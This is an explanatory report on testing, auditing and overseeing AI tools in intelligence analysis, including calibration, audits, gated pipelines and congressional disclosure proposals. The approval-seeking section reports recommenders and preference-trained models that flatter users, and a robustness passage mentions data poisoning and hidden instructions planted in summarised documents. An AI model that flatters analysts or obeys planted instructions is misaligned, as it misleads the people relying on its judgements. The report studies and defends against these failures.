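A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups, as the earlier example of Arabic dialects showed. Facial recognition is the best-known real case. Laperruque cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The systems varied widely and the figures are old, so the study cannot predict how a current product will perform, but it is a reason to test one.

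Laperruque argues that agencies should test systems with the settings they will use in practice, and repeat the tests when the settings or circumstances change. He reports that many law-enforcement bodies, including the FBI, set their facial recognition systems to return a list of possible matches for every search, however weak the matches are. A test that allows the program to answer "no match" would be a poor guide to how these systems perform in use.

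The program is harder to test on small groups of messages, such as those in a rare dialect. Getting 30 of these messages right doesn't show that it is reliable, because a program that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would still get all 30 right about once in every 24 tests. The agency should either test more messages in that dialect or tell its analysts that nobody knows how well the program handles it.

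### Do the probabilities mean what they say?

Many programs attach a probability to each result. A program is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the results are correct. For example, about 90 per cent of the messages it scores at 90 per cent should be relevant. To check this, testers group messages with similar scores and count the relevant ones in each group. The table gives invented results for 1,000 messages.

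| Program's stated probability | Messages | Relevant messages if calibrated | Relevant messages found | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 54 | 9% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 120 | 40% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 | 60% |

This program's probabilities are nearly right for the messages it scores as unlikely to matter but far too high for those at the top of the list, which analysts will read first. The ranking is still useful, because messages with higher scores are more often relevant. The agency could keep the ranking and correct the probabilities, for example by showing 60 per cent where the program gives 90.

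Testers need to measure both how well a program's probabilities match reality (its calibration) and how well it separates relevant messages from the rest. In this example 234 of the 1,000 messages are relevant, so a program that gave every message a probability of 23.4 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on them but would not help anyone choose what to read.

A calibrated program can also become miscalibrated when the agency moves it to a new task. Suppose developers calibrated it on a collection in which one message in ten was relevant, and the agency then uses it where only one in 1,000 is. If relevant and irrelevant messages each look the same as before, the program will still display a score of 90 per cent for messages that now have only about a 7.5 per cent chance of being relevant, unless somebody corrects it.

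### Robustness and decline

A robust program gives nearly the same answer when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. Testers can check this by misspelling words, blurring photographs or giving a language model the same documents in a different order. They should also act as opponents, because smugglers who suspect an agency is reading their messages will change their vocabulary. An opponent might also plant false material in the training data, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will summarise.

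Performance can decline even if the agency doesn't change the software. Slang changes, smugglers switch to new apps, and a supplier may update a model with effects that its customers don't expect. Repeated tests on a fixed set of old messages show whether the software has changed, while tests on a fresh sample each month show whether it still suits current messages. If the score holds steady on the old set but drops on the fresh one, the messages have probably changed. The agency may then need new training data, and returning to the previous version of the software won't help.

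### Testing when the truth is unknown

All these tests assume that somebody knows the right answers, but in intelligence work often nobody does. A suspect whom the agency clears may be innocent, or guilty but careful. If police act on a warning and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plot. Agencies can test on closed cases, but these are mostly cases that someone thought worth investigating, perhaps partly because the tool itself had flagged them.

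Sampling what the tool rejected gives a fairer measure of its performance when relevant items are reasonably common. Suppose an analyst reads the 100 messages the tool ranked highest and finds 40 relevant ones. She then reads 500 at random from the other 9,900 and finds two more. This suggests that the tool missed about 40 relevant messages and so found half of them. But two is a very small number to generalise from. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140, which means the tool found between about a fifth and nine-tenths of the relevant messages. The agency would have to read several thousand more messages to narrow that range much.

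For rarer events, testers can write realistic messages about an imaginary plot and mix them with real ones. They then know the correct answers, but the quality of the test depends on how well they imagine the plot. They also need to keep the test messages secret and replace them regularly, because developers may tune the program to familiar ones. Real opponents also change their methods, so a good result on the methods smugglers used in 2024 is only moderate evidence that the program will perform well on those they use in 2027.

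### When analysts' approval becomes the measure

Judging a tool by whether analysts like its results can mislead, though it is tempting because the truth is hard to establish. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) explains how this can happen with recommenders, programs that choose what to show someone who hasn't typed in a search. An American intelligence research laboratory, which helped to fund the work, had challenged researchers to produce a daily summary of new intelligence for each worker, modelled on the president's. A program that does this must first decide which reports are relevant to each person. It cannot observe relevance directly, so it will probably rely on signs of interest such as clicks and ratings.

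The loop then develops as follows:

1. The recommender shows an analyst some reports and leaves out others.
2. She opens those near the top, partly because they are near the top.
3. What she reads influences what she believes, and so what she chooses to open next.
4. The recommender treats those choices as evidence of relevance and shows her more of the same.
5. It also uses her choices to rank reports for her colleagues, so a whole team may drift towards one topic.

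A second loop is slower and may do more harm. Analysts help to decide what the agency collects. If a recommender has led a team to believe that the weapons are coming by sea, the team will ask for more intelligence on ports. The agency will then hold more reports about ports, and a later search of its data will seem to confirm the team's belief. Stray compares this with Paul Pillar's 2006 account of the intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pillar argued that policymakers repeatedly urged the agencies to look in certain places, and that the resulting volume of reporting made the problem there seem bigger than it was. No recommender was involved, so the comparison supports the second loop only by analogy.

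The evidence for the first loop comes mainly from commercial recommenders and computer simulations. Researchers have shown in experiments with music that an early lead in a ranking can reinforce itself. In simulations of several designs, users' reading also became narrower, but the researchers typically assumed that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. Results from real life are less clear. When researchers paid people to give up social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. Stray did not test an intelligence agency's system, and despite his paper's title, he doesn't report a program that lied. The loop requires only a program that adjusts itself to get approval, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

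Some of these biases have known remedies. For example, engineers can estimate how often people would have clicked on a report if it had appeared lower in the list, and adjust its ranking. Changes in belief are harder to correct because the analyst seldom notices them. That also makes adjustable settings a weak safeguard, and few people use them anyway.

Stray mainly proposes that people rate a sample of the recommender's output against the standards for good analysis. An agency could use the ratings to compare two versions of a system before choosing one. It could also train a model to predict the ratings and use its predictions to rank reports, much as YouTube and Facebook use predicted survey answers. The proposal would be expensive, and it isn't clear who would do the rating. He accepts that human ratings could make a system at best as unbiased as a careful analyst.

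The proposal is sound, but a system trained on predicted ratings might select reports that the raters like rather than reports that analysts find useful. An agency should therefore reserve some fresh ratings for monitoring rather than training. The raters should also read a sample of the reports that the recommender left out. Otherwise they could rate a selection highly even though it omitted the week's most important report.

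Language models trained on people's preferences can learn to flatter. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in October 2023 that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a well-written one that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too agreeable. The company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that this had probably weakened its other safeguards against flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and trials with users, though some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off.

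An agency can test whether summaries favor the analyst's opinion by giving the model the same documents twice, once with a note that she believes a reported arms shipment is real and once with a note that she doubts it. The summary should not change. If it often does, the model may repeat an analyst's own view when she asks for a second opinion.

### Checking the finished report

Stray had in mind the standards in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203. The directive requires each American intelligence agency to evaluate its reports regularly against five general standards, one of which consists of nine rules of tradecraft. The directive doesn't mention AI, so the table shows how five of the nine rules apply to a report that software helped to produce.

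| Directive 203 requires a report to | Question to ask when software ranked the evidence or wrote the draft |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of its sources, data and methods | Does it explain what the program searched, and how much relevant material the program tends to miss? |
| Explain its uncertainties | Do the words for probability reflect evidence, or did the model choose them because they sounded right? |
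| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Can a reviewer find every statement of fact in a source? |
| Assess other plausible explanations | Did the ranking bury messages that support one of them? |
| Explain any change from earlier judgements | Did new evidence change the judgement, or did a new version of the model? |

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. An analyst who trusted the overconfident program described above would call a message scored at 90 per cent "very likely" to be relevant, although the test results justify only "likely". Even if the score is calibrated, a 90 per cent chance that a message concerns weapons does not mean a 90 per cent chance that a shipment exists, because the sender may be boasting or lying.

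Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can judge an event very likely on thin evidence. The directive forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, but it doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence or assign percentages to them. A language model can easily write "high confidence" when no one has assessed the evidence, so a reviewer should ask the analyst to justify the phrase.

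Traceability lets a reviewer follow a judgement back to its evidence. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how reports cite their sources. pangearesearch explains in *Show Your Work* that a report needs a numbered reference each time it cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. When a model has written the draft, the reviewer has to check that each source exists and supports the sentence citing it, and that the sentence keeps the source's qualifications. A real reference that doesn't support its claim may be harder to spot than an invented one.

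Two studies from 2025 suggest that all three checks are necessary. In a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers by four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers and major accuracy problems, including invented details, in 20 per cent. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. For three of the models, including GPT-4o, 26 to 73 per cent of the summaries stated broader conclusions than the originals. An intelligence summary with the same fault might turn "two fishermen reported seeing crates" into "weapons are arriving by sea".

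The percentages in these studies are poor estimates of what an agency would find today, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and an agency would give a model its own documents instead of letting it search the news. But the studies do indicate which mistakes to count. To measure omissions, testers can list the 20 most important facts in a set of documents before the model summarises them, then count how many the summary includes. To measure instability, they can ask for the same summary ten times. If seven summaries describe a shipment as likely and three as unlikely, an analyst who asks only once won't know that the answer depended on chance.

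A report can have clear reasoning, proper references and a careful discussion of alternatives, and still rest on a poor selection of evidence. An evaluator who reads only the finished text won't see that a message far down the list of source material contradicted it. In at least some evaluations, the evaluator should therefore start with the raw material and check whether the report used the right parts of it.

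### Telling readers that AI was used

Since the United States rescinded its 2024 warning rule on analysis based solely on AI, Congress has considered new ones. The main proposal is a bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May. On 5 August, the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended that the Senate pass it.

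The strictest disclosure rule in the bill applies to intelligence that could help select targets for lethal attack. Agencies would have to label the output of any AI system used to develop that intelligence. The label would name the system, describe what it did and give a contact for questions. It would also have to remain visible to everyone who later handled the data, which is sensible because a warning in the first report is of little use if the next analyst copies the conclusion without it.

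The annual intelligence bill would require a clear mark on AI outputs only in targeting. For other intelligence, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposes only a study of whether agencies should identify information that AI has generated or materially modified. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes one of his amendments more broadly, as ensuring that all outputs from an AI system are clearly marked.

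The bill would also write the main standards of Directive 203 into law for reports that draw on all types of intelligence. Most of these reports would need a section explaining their tradecraft, including their sources, uncertainties and alternative explanations. That section would be a natural place to describe the use of AI, although the bill doesn't require this. Reports of fewer than 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief, which contains some of the most influential intelligence, would not need the section.

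The House intelligence committee passed its own version in July. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), that version would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. The Senate bill relies on an official with that title to carry out the study of labels.

Software now translates, transcribes or sorts much of what analysts read, so labelling every use of AI would soon become meaningless. Readers need to know whether AI affected the conclusion and how well it performs at the task it was used for. The 2024 CETaS study of how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to British decision-makers recommended that the assessment itself make sense to a reader with no technical training, with details of the system's performance and limits available to those who want them. It also suggested short, optional expert briefings before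 high-stakes decisions that depend heavily on such intelligence.

For the arms shipment, the first layer might tell a minister that a program selected the messages and probably missed about half of the relevant ones. The test results, with their wide range of uncertainty, could go in an annex. The study is based on what analysts and officials said they needed, so it doesn't show that layered reporting leads to better decisions. Researchers could test that by giving officials the same intelligence with and without the extra information and seeing whether their judgements improved.

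### Who should do the testing?

Developers know their software best and can test parts of it that a customer never sees, but they also want to sell it. Laperruque quotes the facial recognition company Clearview AI as telling police that they would "almost never get a false positive", although any such system can produce them. An agency that tests its own tools has more realistic data and a better idea of the consequences of a mistake, but the managers who chose a tool may be reluctant to learn that it doesn't work.

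Laperruque therefore wants independent experts to test systems before an agency buys them and regularly afterwards, using published methods that other experts can criticise. Secrecy makes this difficult. In testimony in June, Guariglia (2026) argued that government secrecy prevents outsiders, including people who sue the government, from examining training data and how algorithms work. Disclosure also risks helping targets avoid detection, and an agency can argue that even an error rate might reveal which languages or methods it handles badly.

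These are good reasons not to publish some results, but they don't prevent independent testing. Testers with security clearances can work for an organisation that neither built the tool nor uses it, and can publish their methods while keeping the test cases secret. People without clearances can test a commercial model on public documents, as the broadcasters did, and the agency can then check whether the same faults appear with its own material. Laperruque accepts that secrecy is a difficulty but doesn't accept it as an excuse for doing nothing.

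The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill would have the chief AI officers review the agencies' testing methods, which is useful but leaves the work inside the intelligence community. Agencies would also have to send Congress classified reports on new uses of AI that they were considering, covering the tests already done, those still needed, and whether there was money to pay for them. A separate provision would give academic and private researchers access to a government facility for testing AI security. Officials could restrict what the researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The facility would study how opponents might attack AI systems, not how accurately the systems analyse intelligence, but a similar arrangement could work for accuracy.

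Independent testing is of little value if the tester lacks access. An outside expert who receives 500 clean messages chosen by the supplier may know less about the tool than an analyst who has used it for a month. The tester needs to choose the sample, see the settings that analysts use, and be able to report a bad result to someone other than the manager who bought the tool.

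## How can checks be built into the algorithm and the workflow?

Testing a tool doesn't prevent an analyst from using it for an unapproved purpose, but an intelligence service can design its software to block a search unless someone has met the conditions for running it. The FBI's change to its default search setting, described earlier, was a check of this kind. A tool that combines several datasets and suggests new ones needs more checks, and its designers have to decide where to put them.

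### The six factors

In their 2023 study, Janjeva and colleagues drew up a framework to help officials judge whether automated analysis is proportionate. It consists of questions about six factors:

- Datasets: how sensitive the data is, what it could reveal about individuals, and whether a smaller amount would do. Separate questions cover the data for training and testing.
- Results: how accurate and understandable they are, who or what receives them, and whether they could lead to more collection.
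- Human inspection: at which points a person looks at the results, and whether staff can realistically check that many.
- Tool design: what biases and assumptions the tool contains, how much control users have over its thresholds, and whether it is a prototype.
- Data management: who has access to each dataset, and when the service deletes it.
- Timelines and resources: how urgent and serious the threat is, and whether the service has enough computing power to get results in time.

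The framework is meant to help officials spot concerns, compare methods and identify proposals that need closer scrutiny inside the organisation. It doesn't give a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate", and two officers could give the same answers and still disagree about whether the threat justifies the intrusion. It covers the analysis of data that a service has already collected, so it doesn't replace permission to collect data.

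Janjeva and colleagues had not yet tested the framework themselves, and recommended that organisations try it and assess how far it helps. They cited research on EU counter-terrorism laws which warned that officials may write such assessments to support what they already believe. A team that wants a new tool can answer every question in the tool's favour, so somebody outside the team should read the answers.

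The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel builds on the framework. It arranges the framework's questions by stage, from the first idea for an AI model to the use of its results, and adds others, such as why fixed rules wouldn't work as well as AI. The aid is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality. IPCO (2025) says CETaS experts helped develop the aid, so it doesn't independently confirm the framework.

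### A tool that finds associates

Suppose a service is investigating a man it believes carries cash for an extremist group. It wants a tool that searches travel bookings and message records (who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote) and scores other people by how likely they are to be his associates. The developers also want the tool to fetch new data, such as hotel records, whenever it finds a likely associate. The service already holds two years of bookings for four million travellers.

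| Factor | Decisive question | Answer in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Could the service use less data? | Yes. The man has used three ferry routes since March, and bookings on those routes since then cover 50,000 people |
| Results | Could the results lead to more collection? | Yes, so the service removes the fetching function. The tool will only draft a request |
| Human inspection | Can staff check everyone the tool flags? | No. It would flag 600 of the 50,000 people, and two analysts can check 180 a week |
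| Tool design | Who can change the threshold for flagging someone? | Any analyst could. The service limits this to one engineer, who needs a manager's agreement |
| Data management | When will the service delete each copy? | The plan gives a date for the bookings but not for the scores, so the developers must add one |
| Timelines and resources | Could a less intrusive method work in time? | Perhaps. The man travels again in three weeks, and the ferry company could list everyone on his bookings within two days |

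The answer about timing changes what the service should do first. If the ferry company's list identifies the man's associates, running the tool would fail the legal test because a less intrusive method had already worked. If he always books alone, the service has a better reason to search more widely.

Janjeva and colleagues note that a less intrusive method is no real alternative if its results arrive too late, even though timelines and resources may seem secondary to intrusion. The *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel lists urgency and the gravity of the harm among the factors that usually carry more weight. These positions are compatible because urgency can justify an intrusion without reducing it.

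The two analysts would need more than three weeks to review the 600 flagged people, and the man would have travelled by then. The service could assign more analysts or raise the threshold, though a higher threshold would miss more associates. Janjeva and colleagues suggest sketching a graph of how the number of results that need inspection grows with the tool's uncertainty. They expect that the number will usually grow faster than the uncertainty, so a small loss of accuracy could overwhelm the reviewers.

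The service should also compare the training data with the data it will search. If the developers trained the tool on smugglers who travelled in groups, it may flag a coach party and miss a courier who sits alone. A fixed rule might work better, such as flagging anyone who has shared at least three crossings with the man and exchanged messages with him. An analyst could understand and explain this rule much more easily than a score.

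An authorising officer still has to weigh the threat against the intrusion. The same answers might justify the search if the cash is for an imminent attack, but not if it is for leaflets.

### The pipeline, step by step

The service can turn these answers into gates, where the software stops unless a condition is met. The pipeline below is a hypothetical design based on the safeguards and failures already described. There is little public evidence of how well a complete system like this works.

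1. The analyst enters the suspect's name, the purpose of the search, the datasets and the number of the authorisation. If any of these is missing, the software runs no query.
2. The software looks up the authorisation. It continues only if the permission is in force and covers this person, these datasets and this kind of analysis.
3. A filter removes protected material, such as message records from lawyers' and journalists' numbers, before the tool scores anyone.
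4. The tool scores the remaining people. It withholds anyone with less than a 20 per cent chance of being an associate and sends the others to a reviewer. No score goes straight to a watchlist or another program.
5. If a search would put more than 180 files in the queue, the software holds the results until the analyst narrows the search or a manager assigns more reviewers.
6. The reviewer reads the original records and writes down a conclusion. Only the names that she accepts go to the investigators.
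7. If the results point to a new source, the tool drafts a request and stops. An authorising officer decides whether to approve it, and an approved request starts again at step 1.
8. The software deletes rejected and withheld results after 30 days, which gives auditors time to take a sample. It deletes everything else when the legal retention period ends.
9. The software logs every step, including refused searches, with its version and settings. If the log stops working, so does the pipeline.

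| Gate | Failure it prevents | Who can override it | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authorisation | Someone searches without a lawful reason | A duty officer, in an emergency | Analysts paste the same purpose into every request |
| Protected material | Analysts see a suspect's contacts with his lawyer | A legal adviser, with any independent approval the law requires | Nobody updates the list of protected numbers |
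| Uncertain results | A weak link reaches a watchlist as if it were a fact | A senior analyst can read withheld results but cannot pass them on | Managers lower the threshold whenever they want more names |
| Queue limit | Reviewers rush because they have too many files | The head of the unit, for one day | Reviewers accept or reject files in batches |
| New source | Collection spreads to people whom nobody has considered | A duty officer, in an emergency | The officer signs whatever the tool drafts |
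| Deletion | The service keeps data for too long | A legal adviser, for named records and until a fixed date | The adviser renews every extension |
| Log | Nobody can find out what happened | Nobody | The entries are too vague, or nobody reads them |

Analysts can easily fill in the purpose box without thinking. Vieth and Wetzling (2019) report in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* that members of bodies that approve warrants had seen formulaic or copied justifications. Software can flag requests that nearly copy earlier ones. But a language model can now reword the same empty reason each time, so original wording is weak evidence that anyone considered the case. An officer learns more by asking the analyst about the case. TIB, the Dutch committee that approves the use of intrusive powers in advance, can ask for more information or a presentation when a request is unclear.

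Approvers also need time to ask questions. TIB assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, about 18 per working day, and the number rose again in 2025. According to Vieth and Wetzling, the French oversight commission, CNCTR, gave more than 73,000 opinions on surveillance requests in 2018, or about 200 a day. CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) says that use of the most intrusive techniques is growing and that the collection of computer data more than doubled in five years. These totals don't show that anyone approved requests carelessly, and many may have been routine. But a tool that drafts dozens of new requests a day would leave less time for each. Software should therefore check expiry dates and check for missing fields, so people can concentrate on whether the intrusion is justified.

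When the tool drafts a request, it includes only the arguments for collecting more. Before the request goes to the officer, the analyst should have to explain in her own words why a less intrusive source wouldn't be enough.

Results can still spread when new queries are blocked. The 2025 aid from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel includes a question about "model chains", in which one model's results feed another process without human intervention. The results might be used to train another model, to retrain the same one, or as material for another model to analyse. They might also enter a dataset from which the first model later collects. For example, if the service retrained the associate-finder on the tool's own unchecked flags, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. The gate in step 4 therefore has to cover retraining as well as watchlists.

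Deletion can conflict with the need to explain a result later. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advised American government agencies to make automated decisions reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. This requires keeping records of each version and its settings. The advice concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether someone qualifies for benefits, but an arrest based partly on the associate-finder would raise the same problem. If the service had deleted the bookings, nobody could rerun the search. The service could keep the inputs behind any result that someone acted on, with strict limits on access, and keep only the software version, settings and totals for the rest.

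### Checking the gates

If a gate never blocks anything, analysts may be careful or the gate may be broken. Planted test cases can help show which. Testers can submit a request with an expired authorisation, add an invented lawyer's number to the message records, or store a fake booking that is past its deletion date. They know what should happen in each case. Each planted record needs a hidden mark so that the software can remove it before it reaches an investigation.

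A perfect result on a few planted records proves little. A filter that misses one protected record in 20 has about a one-in-five chance of catching all of 30 planted records, but less than a one-in-20 chance of catching all of 60. The planted records should also vary, because a filter that recognises a law firm's main number may miss a solicitor's new mobile phone.

Random audits should include people the tool didn't flag. Suppose the tool has scored 50,000 people over several months as possible associates of many suspects, and 2,000 of them fell just below the threshold. An auditor reads 200 files from this group and finds six associates, which suggests that the tool missed about 60 there. She then reads 200 files from the people with lower scores and finds none, but there could still be about 700 associates among these more than 47,000 people without any appearing in her sample. Concentrating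 on files near the threshold finds mistakes efficiently, but it cannot show that there are few mistakes elsewhere.

The auditor should read flagged and unflagged files in mixed order, without seeing their scores. Audits also intrude on the people whose files she reads, so the service should limit what she can see and delete her copies afterwards.

A stop rule sets in advance when the service will switch the tool off. Suppose reviewers check 100 flagged people a week and confirmed 40 per cent of those they checked during the trial. The service could pause the tool in any week when they confirm fewer than 25. If the true rate stayed at 40 per cent, chance would cause a pause less than once in 1,000 weeks. If it fell to 20 per cent, the rule would stop the tool in the first week about 87 per cent of the time, but if it fell only to 30 per cent, the chance of a pause would be 11 per cent each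 week. A second rule could pause the tool after fewer than 130 confirmations in four weeks, which would detect a fall to 30 per cent about 85 per cent of the time.

These rules depend on reviewers' decisions, so they fail if reviewers stop checking. A reviewer who confirmed everyone the tool flagged would make it look perfect. An unusually high confirmation rate should therefore prompt an audit, and a rise in the number of associates found among unflagged people should be a reason to pause. Some failures justify action without statistics. If the filter lets through even one lawyer's number planted as a test, the service should stop the pipeline until engineers find out why.

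Someone other than the team that relies on the tool should decide when to restart it. Landau and colleagues recommend that every automated system that affects individuals have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automation even after a lot of money has been spent on it. For an intelligence service, this means keeping enough staff who can do the work by hand. Landau and colleagues also say that frequent challenges to a system's decisions are a sign that it may need to be redesigned or retired. The people in the travel records don't know about the search and cannot challenge it, so the service has to rely on audits instead.

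### Automated tools for external overseers

External overseers can also use software to inspect these checks themselves, instead of relying on the intelligence service's account of them. Vieth and Wetzling proposed seven tools, six based on data or scoring and one on regular meetings. They drew on interviews, a workshop with overseers and examples from fields such as banking, but did not test the tools.

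| Proposal | How it would help an overseer | Evidence of use by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter check | Search stored data for records that a filter should have removed | CTIVD had reviewed Dutch filters for intercepted data |
| Pattern detector | Find unusual searches in the logs | Denmark's oversight board had access to logs and found analysing them important |
| Data-sharing alert | Flag transfers to foreign services with poor records | Dutch services rated foreign partners, but an alert based on the ratings was only a proposal |
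| Deletion monitor | Find unusual patterns in what a service deletes, and when | Sweden's inspectorate reportedly analysed deletion statistics |
| Authorisation tracker | Link data to the warrant that allowed its collection | British inspectors could search applications for words such as "journalist", which is only part of the idea |
| Risk score | Decide which systems to inspect first | Denmark's board used one |
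| Meetings with telecoms companies | Learn how companies carry out warrants | Some overseers had contacts, and British companies had to report certain errors |

The deletion monitor could show whether a service deletes data from its databases just before an inspection. The pattern detector is harder to set up because a broad search of the logs may produce too many false alerts, while a narrow one may find nothing. Some software can replay an analyst's searches in order, which may reveal an innocent explanation for a suspicious burst of activity.

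The Danish board gives each system a risk score from 0 to 12 and counts what it doesn't know as a risk. Suppose it learns that a service has built the associate-finder. The tool handles a lot of personal data (2 points), and the board doesn't know whether there are checks on legal compliance (3) or internal inspections (3). It has never inspected the tool itself (2). The total is 10, which falls in the highest of the four risk categories. If the service then shows that the legal checks work and leave logs, and that satisfactory internal inspections found no errors, the score drops to 4. This rewards a service for explaining its systems. But careless internal inspections that find nothing can also lower the score, as Vieth and Wetzling recognise, so the board adds a more detailed assessment before it plans its inspections.

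Most of these tools depend on direct access, which lets overseers log in to a service's systems and choose what to examine. Vieth and Wetzling counted at least six European countries where overseers had this in 2019, including Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands. Public evidence about adoption since then is sparse and mostly concerns access, not software. In the 2025 interface survey described earlier, most overseers could see logs, but two lacked adequate tools to analyse them. Better software won't help if the service doesn't record the necessary information, as CTIVD found with the Dutch access logs.

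Vieth and Wetzling want intelligence services to consult overseers while they are designing a system. French law already requires the oversight body's opinion on how services label data. An overseer who helped design a check may be reluctant to admit that it doesn't work. Vieth and Wetzling say that experience in Denmark and the Netherlands shows overseers can advise without losing their independence, but the evidence for this seems to come partly from overseers' own accounts. Having different staff give the advice and carry out the inspections would reduce the risk.

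Governments have also objected that remote access could give hackers another way in, although overseers can follow the same security rules as the service. Another objection, which Vieth and Wetzling took more seriously, is that overseers would waste scarce staff on repeating the service's checks. Overseers do need to repeat a few, because they can't otherwise tell whether the service is checking honestly. But it makes sense for the service to test its filter every day and for the overseer to run its own planted records through it at unpredictable times.

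### When systems feed one another

Even if every check in the pipeline worked perfectly, the service as a whole could still intrude too far. Janjeva and colleagues suggested counting and mapping the service's systems, which would show how they connect but not how much they together reveal about any one person.

Connected systems can turn one weak suspicion into what looks like strong evidence. Suppose the associate-finder gives a woman a 30 per cent chance of being the courier's associate because she often takes the same ferry. A border program selects her for questioning because of that score. A third program counts the questioning as a sign of risk, and the associate-finder uses that program's output when it runs again. Its estimate rises to 60 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about her. To prevent this, each result needs a record of the data and scores behind it, and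 each program has to exclude evidence that came from its own earlier output.

Measuring the total intrusion on each person is difficult, because a central list of every system that holds someone's data would itself be very intrusive. An auditor could instead choose 100 people at random from the travel bookings and trace them through all the service's systems. If 30 of them appeared in five or more systems despite being of no intelligence interest, the service would have to explain why it had connected those systems.

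Some limits can apply to the total amount of surveillance from the start. French law caps how many surveillance measures can run at once under certain powers, which forces the services to choose between targets. An authorisation tracker would let a judge see what other surveillance of the same person is already under way before approving more. It would also show when a service had collected data under a warrant and hardly used it. Janjeva and colleagues warn that extra surveillance may eventually prevent too little additional harm to justify the intrusion. They acknowledge that this point is hard to identify, but evidence that nobody used the last three datasets a service collected would suggest that the service had passed it.

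### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Some technologies let a service analyse data while seeing less of it. The simplest is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The associate-finder could show a reviewer "traveller 4,172" and reveal the name only after she decided the connection was worth investigating. This is easy to implement, but a travel history, like the phone locations described earlier, can identify someone even without a name.

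Private matching goes further. The service and the ferry company could each encode their list so that a program finds the telephone numbers they have in common, without either side reading the rest of the other's list. The service would then not need to copy 50,000 bookings. Other methods can calculate with encrypted data, but they usually need much more computing power than ordinary analysis.

Janjeva and colleagues reported in 2023 that some people doubted whether such methods were practical, because of the technical resources required. They cited a Royal Society report from January of that year, which found the business case unclear for potential users. The technology may have become cheaper since, but the ferry company would still need compatible software and staff who understood it. An exact match would also miss a phone number the company had recorded without its country code, and an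 analyst who couldn't see the bookings would be unlikely to notice.

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, can replace real people's bookings in many tests of the gates. It is less useful for measuring how many associates the tool misses, because the people who design the data may not anticipate what a real courier would do.

Deleting data reliably is difficult, so Vieth and Wetzling suggest, as one possible solution, encrypting records at the end of their retention period and requiring permission to open them. This would be better than leaving the records open to analysts, but worse for privacy than deletion, since a later government could loosen the rules for opening them.

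A service may also argue that training a better tool on real people's data will reduce intrusion later. Janjeva and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend measuring whether it does. Suppose engineers use 10,000 people's records to improve the associate-finder, and analysts then read 120 files a week instead of 180. If using a record for training intrudes as much as an analyst reading a file, the reduction will take more than three years to make up for the training. People disagree about whether the two are equally intrusive, but the service can at least count the files analysts read and check whether the number fell as promised.

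None of these technologies makes an unjustified search acceptable. They may even encourage a service to run more searches by making each one easier and less visibly intrusive, so the check on purpose and authorisation has to come first.

### An emergency route

Most of the checks cause no noticeable delay, because software can verify an authorisation or filter out a lawyer's number in seconds. Human review and approval of new sources take longer, and people could die while an analyst waits. An emergency route therefore only needs to speed up those two steps.

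Suppose the service learns at six in the evening that the courier will meet an armed man at a port at midnight. The tool has flagged 40 people, and a hotel's records might show which of them is the armed man. The emergency route could work like this:

1. The analyst states the threat, the data she needs and why waiting would be dangerous.
2. A duty officer outside the investigation decides by telephone. If the officer agrees, the software opens the hotel's records for 24 hours and no other new source.
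3. The filter, the log and automatic deletion stay on. The service calls in more reviewers, and the software marks any name that they haven't reached as unchecked wherever it appears.
4. The service tells its external overseer immediately. Within three working days, the overseer decides whether the search was lawful and urgent.
5. If the overseer decides that it was not, the service stops using the data, deletes it and informs everyone who received the results.

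One reviewer would need more than 13 hours to read 40 files at 20 minutes each, but six could finish in just over two hours. Adding reviewers is expensive, but safer than skipping the review when armed police may act on the result. The label on unchecked names also matters more in an emergency, when analysts tend to accept more false positives.

British law has a similar procedure for urgent warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an urgent warrant before a judge has approved it, but a Judicial Commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it is issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material collected under it.

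Later review cannot undo everything. Deleting the hotel's records doesn't make the analyst forget who shared a room, and police may already have stopped the wrong man. The overseer should judge the officer's decision by what the officer knew at the time. If the overseer approved only the emergencies that turned out to be real, officers would learn to avoid reasonable precautions and to hope that reckless actions succeeded.

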